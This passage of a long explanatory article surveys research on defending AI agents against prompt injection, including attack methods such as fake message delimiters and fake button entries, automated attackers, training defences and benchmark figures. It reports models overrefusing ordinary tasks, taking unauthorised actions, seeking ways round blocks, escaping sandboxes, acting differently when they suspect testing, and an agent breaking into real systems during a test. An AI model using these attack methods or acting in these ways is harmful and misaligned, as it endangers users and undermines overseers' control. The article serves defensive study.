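Most of these researchers tested their designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 ordinary tasks and a set of instructions that attackers might plant in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES when policy checks were off. They counted none against either agent when the checks were on.

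The next table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack, and the share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds in the data.

| Environment | Tasks whose steps depend on the data | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
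| Slack | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES restores some of the usefulness lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policy allows many tools even after the agent has read untrusted text and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Many banking tasks would fail even with a better model, because they require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the checks are designed to prevent. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, but the user would probably see only an assistant that can't follow a file they asked it to follow.

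Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but others have completed far fewer tasks with it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tried CaMeL with four newer models on the 21 Slack tasks. It completed 13 to 17 without policy checks and only 4 to 6 with them. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

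All three comparisons come from people with a rival system, and the results can depend heavily on details of the setup. For example, CaMeL's planner writes code to process a tool's output before any output is available, so it needs a description of the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format and that CaMeL isn't reasonably useful without it. But Zhou and colleagues, like Garby and colleagues, compared CaMeL with its checks on and off, so a poor setup is unlikely to explain the whole drop, most of which seems to come from the policies.

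The two designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL, which plans once, and 29.6 times for FIDES, which sends the planner the whole history again at every step.

Zhou and colleagues try to keep the guarantee without fixing the plan in advance. Their agent writes short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type specifies the effects it may have, such as writing to a file. Ordinary code rejects any program of the wrong type before it runs. The agent can read a result and pass it to a sub-agent that writes the next program, but the sub-agent never gets more permissions than its parent. With policies on, this design completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but took about three times as long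 to run.

The same method prevents some mistakes that involve no attacker. In one test, agents compiled bibliographies, and the types allowed only entries fetched from a trusted database. An ordinary agent got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while the restricted agent made no such errors in 925.

AgentDojo's attacks have become too easy to resist to be a good test of security. All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 Slack attacks, even with the checks off. The researchers therefore simulated a successful attack by replacing a sub-agent's task with the attacker's instruction whenever the sub-agent read one. Between 16 and 42 per cent of the injections succeeded without the checks, depending on the model, but none of the 735 succeeded for any model with the checks on. This is a much better test of Willison's approach than counting how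 often a model ignores an old attack, because the approach assumes that some attack will eventually work on the model.

### False data without an instruction

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that contain no instruction for the model to obey. An attacker sends an email whose body includes the punctuation that normally separates one message from the next, followed by a fake message from Alice. The mail software correctly treats this as one email from the attacker, but the model may read it as two. If it does, and the user has asked the assistant to do whatever Alice wants, the assistant does what the attacker wants by following the user's instruction. The punctuation doesn't have to be exact, since dollar signs in place of quotation marks fooled GPT-5.2 almost as often.

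The same trick works on web pages. Some browsing agents give the model a list of the page's buttons, numbered in order. An attacker writes a product review containing a fake entry for a "Read More" button, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model selects the fake "Read More" button to see more of them, and the agent buys the product. Choi and colleagues got this to work against Claude in Chrome and two other agents, but not against ChatGPT Atlas, which used random codes that an attacker couldn't guess.

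They also added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran it with GPT-5.2. Against an undefended agent, the benchmark's 935 planted instructions succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time and the false data succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time. CaMeL without policies lowered the false data's success rate only to 25 per cent, because the quarantined model extracted false values and the program used them. With CaMeL's normal policies the rate was still 23.1 per cent, which Choi and colleagues traced to a bug that removed the tags from values the quarantined model had extracted.

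CaMeL's strict mode also tags values with the conditions that led to them. It stopped every attack but completed only 36.5 per cent of the ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for the undefended agent. Some of the loss may come from the test's policies, which Choi and colleagues had extended to cover what the assistant tells the user.

Tags can handle the fake message from Alice because the mail software records that the name came from the body of someone else's email. They help less with Marek's refund, where a real colleague may be making a false claim. In that case, the policy has to specify in advance whose claim is enough to authorize a payment, which is the kind of norm that contextual integrity describes.

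Writing such rules for every tool is hard. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits that he still has not fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. Even a sensible rule can fail if the code that enforces it has a bug. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 bug that made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, check only the first of several chained commands against its list of forbidden ones.

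One response is to build less general assistants. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. These designs suit an assistant that only files invoices, but not one that must deal with whatever arrives on Monday morning.

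### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) tries to avoid writing a separate disclosure policy for each task by comparing the assistant with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same software checks, but its model never obeys untrusted content. The assistant is "relatively secure" if the reference agent also has every leak the assistant has. More exactly, if an attacker can use the assistant to tell apart two possible values of the user's private data, some message to the reference agent must also let the attacker tell them apart.

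Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger writes "send your calendar" without mentioning a meeting, and the assistant obeys. The assistant fails the classical standard, noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on private data. It would fail even if it sent the calendar only to people who asked for a meeting. Its reply meets the standard of relative security, because the stranger could have got the same calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting. If the stranger adds "also include the reset code" and the assistant does, it fails relative security too, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

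Dongol's main theorem is about a "fence", a rule that permanently withdraws certain tools as soon as the assistant reads untrusted content. If the fence covers every tool that a planted instruction could call, the assistant is relatively secure whatever its plan. To see why, suppose a planted instruction makes the model try to send a message. The software refuses, the attacker sees nothing, and the assistant returns to the same point in its plan. The reference agent has waited at that point, so the attacker sees the same messages from both.

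The fence has to be in place before the assistant reads the email. If the assistant withdraws the sending tool a step later, a planted instruction can first make it send out whatever is already in memory. The fence also prevents the assistant from replying to the email if replying needs one of the withdrawn tools. Dongol notes that the definition does not capture this loss, because the reference agent can't reply either.

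The proofs run to about 31,600 lines in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and cover the general theorems and 25 small example agents. Ten of the agents are secure, nine leak, and the security of the other six depends on conditions such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Most of the "secure" verdicts apply only to the particular attack in the example. One of the leaking agents uses tags modelled on CaMeL's normal mode. It sends only a public 1 or 0, but a planted instruction can make the choice between them depend on private notes.

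The fence theorem is more general but also has limits. It assumes that each planted instruction causes a single tool call, and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys, so its obedience can't depend on the secrets. It also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem covers only leaks, so a planted instruction that deletes all of Alice's files without revealing anything does not count as a failure. It requires a plan made before the assistant reads anything untrusted, which excludes ordinary agents that choose each step as they go.

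The comparison also does not detect a bad plan. If the planner misunderstands a request for a summary and adds a step that cancels clashing appointments, the reference agent also cancels the dentist appointment, so the comparison finds no difference. Finally, the theorems describe a mathematical model of an assistant. They apply to a real one only if every tool call passes through the checks and refused calls have no effect that the attacker can see.

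### Proving the right thing

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than leaks. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of how its actions affect the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification according to that model. An email assistant is one of the easier cases, because its actions are tool calls that software can list and block. It is much harder to specify which effects on a hospital or an economy are acceptable, or to model those effects accurately enough for a proof to hold in the real world.

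Writing the proofs used to be a major obstacle too, since a computer-checked proof about even a small program could take specialists a long time, but this is changing quickly. Dongol used Claude Code, running Anthropic's models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, to help generate the Isabelle theorems and proofs. Willison's objection to AI defences doesn't apply here, because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Isabelle, which is ordinary software, rejects a proof that contains a mistake.

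But a proof checked in Isabelle doesn't show that its definition of security is the one Alice would want. Dongol gives an example in which the attacker may send the assistant one guess at a secret, and the assistant says whether the guess is right. A planted instruction then makes the assistant send the whole secret. This still counts as secure under relative security, because for any two secrets, some guess would have told them apart. But if the secret were a six-digit code, an honest guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right, while the planted instruction reveals the code at once. Dongol also gives a stricter definition, under which this assistant is not secure, and Isabelle can check proofs about either definition.

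The definition also has the odd consequence that removing a tool can make a secure assistant insecure. Suppose the plan deliberately includes sending private data to the attacker, and a planted instruction leaks the same data by a different route. The assistant counts as secure because the reference agent also discloses the data. If a developer removes the tool that the plan uses as a precaution, the reference agent no longer discloses the data, and the same planted leak makes the assistant count as insecure.

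When proofs take less work, people can try a definition on many small examples, which can help them find such problems. A disproof is also useful because it supplies two secrets and an attacker's message that a developer can try on the real assistant. But people still have to decide whether the verdicts make sense, and Dongol's paper relied on people to check that its definitions and theorems matched the versions in Isabelle. For the document that Bob requested, a model could write the proof that the software enforces its policy, but the user, or someone acting for them, would still have to decide whether an address that appears only in the meeting notes is good enough.

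## The view that training and constant testing will make AI safe enough

Engineers like Willison want a guarantee that holds even when the model does the wrong thing. Most AI developers accept a weaker standard. Locks, aircraft and payment cards all fail sometimes, but people use them because the failures are rare and the losses bearable. By that standard, an assistant can be safe enough if it resists nearly every attack and new models keep improving.

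Schneier and Vassilev both doubt that anyone can close every gap, but they partly agree with this view. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026), Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. His claim of impossibility goes further than the proofs do. Vassilev, whose theorem NIST publicised as proof that some prompt will always work, thinks defenders can still make such prompts very hard to find.

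### Making an attack cost more than it yields

Vassilev's programme, as NIST describes it, has three parts. Red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf, search constantly for prompts that break it. Developers keep updating the guardrails against whatever the red teams find. Because some attacks will still get through, operators limit the damage and prepare to recover quickly. For the inbox assistant, a red team might send thousands of messages like the courier's notice, and the developer would train the next version to resist the ones that worked. The mail service might hold messages to new addresses for ten minutes so the user can cancel them.

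The aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev points out that finding and using unknown flaws in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a state. OpenAI reasons similarly about jailbreaks that work across many forbidden requests. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expects some of these to exist for any model of this kind, and tries to ensure that finding one takes considerable time and effort. In one part of OpenAI's search, just running the model under attack used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Its testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot.

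But an attacker can spread the cost over many victims. An email that costs $1,000 to develop costs ten cents per victim if it works on 10,000 people whose assistants run the same model. Vassilev writes that a weakness found in one company's system is usually soon exploited in others that share it. Mass use also reveals the attack, so the attacker's profit depends partly on how quickly the developer responds.

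Attackers can practise in private, too. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker of the same name that OpenAI tested on an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulation before using them on the real machine. It got the machine's agent to mark an expensive item down to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

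### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers train models to follow an order of priority, often called an instruction hierarchy. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then text that tools return, such as emails and web pages. Developers train the model on conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward it for following the higher-ranked one.

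OpenAI published results for one round of this training on a small model, GPT-5 Mini. The model's score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86, and its score for how much people preferred its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The training also needs good attacks, which human testers produce slowly. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other. It rewarded GPT-Red for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that worked over 95 per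 cent of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family.

### The attacker moves second

Attackers can study a defence once its developer publishes it. Many early defences looked excellent because their inventors tested them on a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead tuned their attacks to each of twelve published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

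In one of their methods, an attacking model writes a set of candidate texts, another model scores how close each came to succeeding, and the attacker revises the best ones over hundreds of attempts. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on a version of Meta-SecAlign, which had been the best-defended open model. When the model was given six fixed styles of planted instruction, at least one worked in 2.9 per cent of cases. The revision method, allowed 800 attempts per case, succeeded in 93.7 per cent.

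Chen and colleagues traced the weakness to two features of Meta-SecAlign's training, and their own method, Secure Preference Optimization (SecPO), changes both.

### What Secure Preference Optimization rewards

Both methods train a model on pairs of answers. The trainers take an ordinary request with some accompanying data and plant a second instruction in the data. The good answer is the one the original, undefended model gives when nothing is planted, and the bad answer is the one it gives to the planted instruction. Training makes the model more likely to give the good answer and less likely to give the bad one when the data contains a planted instruction.

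The two methods differ in what they compare the model with. Both minimise a loss of the form

−log σ( β [ log(*P*good / *P*bad) − log(*R*good / *R*bad) ] )

where *P* is the probability that the model in training gives to each answer, and *R* is the probability that a reference model gives to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.1, controls how much the comparison counts. The loss is small when the model favours the good answer much more strongly than the reference does.

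Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard training method that keeps a model close to its starting point so that it doesn't lose its other skills. Here the starting point is the original model reading the same planted instruction. That model obeys the instruction, so the training also holds the new model close to the behaviour it is supposed to remove.

In SecPO, the reference is the original model reading the data without the planted instruction. An ideal model would respond the same way with or without that instruction. Nobody has such a model, but the trainers planted the instruction themselves, so they can remove it to see how the ideal model would answer.

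Suppose the original model is nine times as likely to give the bad answer as the good one when its input contains the planted instruction, and 999 times as likely to give the good answer when it doesn't. A half-trained model is equally likely to give either answer when the instruction is present. DPO compares its odds of giving the good answer with the original model's odds on the same input. They are already nine times higher, so the training signal weakens. SecPO uses the original model's odds without the instruction, which are still 999 times higher than the half-trained model's, so its training signal is about one and a half times as strong as DPO's. The difference is largest for examples where the planted instruction changed the original model's behaviour most.

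The other change is in the attacks used for training. Meta-SecAlign trained on simple planted instructions in a fixed format. Chen and colleagues had an attacking model propose eight versions of each instruction, kept the one that worked best on the current model, and repeated this 30 times, for 240 attempts per example. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then reused the finished attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

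The next table gives attack success rates for the larger model. Where the attacker had several attempts, one success was enough.

| Attack on Qwen3.6-27B | Attempts per case | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger training attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, fixed attacks | 6 | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| General requests, breeding method | 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| General requests, branching search | 800 | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
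| General requests, specially trained attacker | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, breeding method | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

None of the adaptive methods in the table was used in training, so the model's resistance extended beyond the attack it was trained on. Against the breeding method on general requests, stronger training attacks alone lowered the rate from 93.7 to 60.9 per cent, and the new loss lowered it to 13.3. The average score on six tests of ordinary ability barely changed.

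This is the best evidence in the open literature that training can hold up against attackers who adapt. On AgentDojo, the average cost of a successful attack also rose from $5.92 to $34.90. Those averages leave out failed searches, but Chen and colleagues released a cheaper version of the attack that runs on all 80 of their AgentDojo cases for under $200. If it broke the same seven cases as the expensive version, each success would cost less than $29, including the cost of failed searches.

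That cost is well below the €340 in Marek's refund email, so by Vassilev's standard attacking this model is still too cheap. Real attacks would usually be harder, because the test let the attacker see the user's request and the surrounding data, and try again hundreds of times. Chen and colleagues suggest making attacks even more expensive by having the strongest models refuse to help build them. They saw such refusals from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but three Chinese models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, were willing to help.

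### The attacks that still work

The attacks that still succeed against SecPO often present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. On DTaP, a benchmark of agent tasks in 12 areas, 140 of 1,838 fixed attacks succeeded. In 75 of those cases the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether it was finished would have noticed nothing wrong.

SecPO also assumes that the agent can distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. This works for a stranger's email, but less well when a user types "do what Anna asks". Its training examples teach the model to answer as if the planted instruction were absent. But if Anna asks for the contract, a good assistant has to mention her request in its summary and send the contract only after the user agrees. Chen and colleagues say that getting a model to reliably follow instructions in data only when they fit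 the user's request is an open problem. They also expect attackers to make more use of false information, such as a made-up bug report.

A model can also look secure because it refuses too much. Claude Opus 5, one of the most resistant commercial models, completed only 70.0 per cent of the ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans based on what they read. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3 per cent, and even the undefended Qwen model completed 71.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues examined the failures and found that excessive refusals explained much of the gap.

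### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, found some of the lowest published attack success rates. The model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, which arrive in material the agent reads. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 96.23 per cent of the indirect attacks.

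OpenAI and Anthropic also use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public contests to break AI agents and collects the attacks. Schneier's post quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took a figure for coding from Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model.

| Model and test | Who attacked | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt to this model? | Attack success rate |
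|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Yes, but OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach in training | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Yes, with the same reservation | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks chosen from earlier contests | 15 | No | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | No | 0.2% |
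| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | No | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, coding | Adaptive attacks in Anthropic's tests | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |

OpenAI's two success rates for indirect attacks on Astra, 0.21 and 8.5 per cent, differ partly because the second gives the attacker 15 attempts. But 15 independent attempts, each with a 0.21 per cent chance of success, would produce a success only about 3 per cent of the time. Another likely reason is that OpenAI had trained Astra to resist GPT-Red in particular, the attacker behind the first result, while the attacks behind the second came from people who had never seen Astra.

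Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0 per cent of cases, whereas OpenAI reported 27.0 per cent for the same model. The two companies may have selected different attacks or used different safeguards. Syed and colleagues similarly warn that results from research papers are not directly comparable, because the defences work at different layers.

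How often attacks succeed also depends on the type of agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. But VentureBeat found in Anthropic's February card that attackers succeeded against one kind of agent 57.1 per cent of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on.

Google's models appear mainly in other companies' comparisons. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an older Gray Swan test in which attack success rates reached 92 per cent among a group of models that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 did better, with rates of 4.7 per cent after one attempt and 63 per cent after a hundred.

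Trade reports say that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, but the second number is doubtful. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes it to a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, and dates OpenAI's report to 7 October, although the card's appendix on Sol appeared on 22 September. The appendix gives the indirect results in a chart, and its text describes only "substantial improvements" for Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. According to the same blog, Luna resisted 95.80 per cent of indirect injections, so 4.20 per cent succeeded. Luna's predecessor let through only 2.94 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If both numbers were right and the tests were the same, Luna would be less resistant than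 its predecessor, which contradicts OpenAI's description.

### Is overreach falling too?

Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not have stopped the assistant from cancelling the dentist's appointment, because no attacker was involved. A more capable model may overreach more, because it keeps trying when something blocks it. The security company NeuralTrust points out that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions, such as deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, more often than GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI attributed this to greater persistence.

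GPT-6 Astra reversed that trend in OpenAI's tests. The company gave its models office work in simulated email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, though every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a written policy on when the model should ask the user for approval.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
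|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often users will encounter such failures. Giving the older model the written policy reduced unauthorised transactions almost as much as replacing it with Astra did. Some overreach therefore seems to come from models not knowing what they need permission for, and a developer can fix that without waiting for the next model.

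Another test, which OpenAI wrote after it had finished training Astra, checked what models did when they were blocked, for example by being denied access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the block in 64 per cent of trials and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI also had Astra redo in a simulation more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

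Anthropic has measured whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can work without touching anything else. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less prone to escape in the company's controlled tests. The improvement should also matter to ordinary users, because Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

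GPT-6 Astra also shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 8.83 per cent of tasks in OpenAI's simulation, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 2.56 per cent for Sol. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, some of the fall in overreach may not carry over to ordinary use.

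## The view that securing AI will do harm of its own

Some security measures and security tests cause collateral damage, meaning harm to people who were not their targets. A filter may block honest work, and training against prompt injection may make a model worse at judging what its user wants. In July 2026, tests of how well AI models can attack computers led to break-ins at real companies. Critics also argue that security products give their buyers false confidence, and that reserving the strongest models for chosen defenders leaves everyone else exposed.

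Few of these critics want to leave AI unsecured, but they want each safeguard to prevent more harm than it causes. An attack success rate alone can't show whether a safeguard meets that standard.

### Honest work that filters block

Suppose an AI service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It stops 99 attacks and 9,999 innocent requests, or 101 innocent requests for every attack. The filter could flag only about one innocent request in 10,000 if it were to block no more innocent requests than attacks.

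Whether the filter is worth having depends on how much harm the attacks would have done and how much it hinders honest users. Making honest users rephrase a question is justified if it stops attackers from emptying bank accounts, but delaying doctors in a hurry is not justified if the attackers only wanted a rude poem.

The security figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publicise most are attack success rates, which don't show how much legitimate work the same safeguards block. A filter's false positive rate depends on how strict its operator makes it, so researchers often report AUROC, a measure that covers every setting. AUROC is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent message. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

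Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on a mix of emails that falsely claimed the assistant had permission to act and neutral versions that made no such claim. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, close to random guessing. A filter that guessed at random would have to flag about 99 per cent of the neutral emails to catch 99 per cent of the false claims. The test was difficult, though, because such filters are trained to detect phrases like "ignore all instructions", and none of the emails contained one.

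Flagging activity for review doesn't have to stop anyone's work. In August 2026, Anthropic began searching about 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had attacked real computers during tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Seven runs involved serious incidents, or about one for every 1.3 million transcripts the scan picked out. It would have been absurd to block requests on the basis of that scan. Because the scan was used only to choose what to read afterwards, it delayed nobody, but it also came too late to prevent the damage.

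False alarms can also make the people who check them less careful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed real warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new tasks faster than it could check them.

### The investigators whose requests were refused

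The best-documented case of a safeguard blocking defenders comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, using leading models through their developers' commercial services. This meant submitting many real attack commands. Because the developers' guardrails could not tell an investigator from an attacker, they blocked the requests.

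The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused, but its later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

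Press reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model are correct, but the model's origin mattered less than staff being able to run it themselves. Doing so also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it mentioned, inside the company.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, took the episode as proof that guardrails had impaired defensive security. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that defenders in the middle of an attack need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the argument. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

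Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had needed to change tools because of the guardrails on Anthropic's models, but the lack of guardrails on OpenAI's models had helped cause the break-in itself. In a later test, OpenAI found that its normal production set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during such an evaluation. This is strong evidence for having guardrails, though it doesn't justify guardrails that fail to distinguish investigators from attackers.

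The same difficulty could arise in biology, where a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask similar questions about how a virus spreads.

### Training that weakens judgement

Security training can have side effects that are harder to notice than a filter's false positives, which are visible to the people it blocks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed this with an experiment on an email assistant.

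They built 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair, a colleague in the contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version says that company rules have already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the neutral version says only that an automated reply would be fine.

The researchers then combined each email with two requests from the user, giving four combinations. In the restrictive request, the user asks only for a summary, for example of what is pending in their legal mail. In the permissive request, the user tells the assistant to reply and confirm receipt. Only the user's request should determine what the assistant does, so whatever the email claims, it should never send a reply after the restrictive request and should nearly always send one after the permissive request.

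They ran all four on Llama 3.3 70B and on SecAlign-70B, a version of it that Meta SecAlign's training had made more resistant to prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B | Correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% | 0% |
| Summarise only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% | 0% |
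| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% | About 100% |
| Reply | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% | About 100% |

The ordinary model sent an unauthorised reply about half the time. Security training raised that rate by about 35 percentage points, while the false claim of authority raised either model's rate by only three or four.

The user's words also had less effect on the security-trained model. With the neutral emails, changing the request from "summarise" to "reply" raised Llama's sending rate by 47.5 points but SecAlign's by only 14.6. Training meant to make the model prioritise its user over strangers seems to have made it less responsive to the user's request.

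Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested. The training may have taught the model to resist text that looks like an attack, which these polite emails do not. It may also have assumed a simpler setting in which the assistant should never act on outside text, whereas the standing instructions in this experiment allowed an action if the user had authorised it or if a company policy that the assistant could verify supported it.

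A second experiment used about 4,300 prompt injections that people had written by hand and hidden in ordinary emails. The assistant had to summarise the emails and raise a security alert about anything suspicious. Neither model sent any mail it shouldn't have. But Llama flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections, while SecAlign flagged only 54.6 per cent, which is about 1,500 fewer warnings.

The two models have the same attack success rate in this test, so a developer who measured only that would miss the difference. An injection that an assistant silently ignores does no immediate harm, but the user doesn't find out that someone is trying to get at their mail and can't warn a colleague whose assistant might obey the next one.

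The experiment covers one model and one method of training, and an unwanted acknowledgement is a minor failure. Without any security training, a model may follow nearly every injection it reads, which would do its user much more harm. The side effect also isn't inevitable, since in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Astra resisted more injections than GPT-5.6 Sol and sent far fewer unauthorised messages. OpenAI changed many things between those models, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

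### The break-in at Hugging Face

Security tests can do more direct damage. To learn how well a model can attack computers, developers let it try, usually with some safeguards switched off, because they learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses. They rely on the test environment to keep the attack away from real systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string known as a flag. The agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had put them in isolated virtual computers with no internet access.

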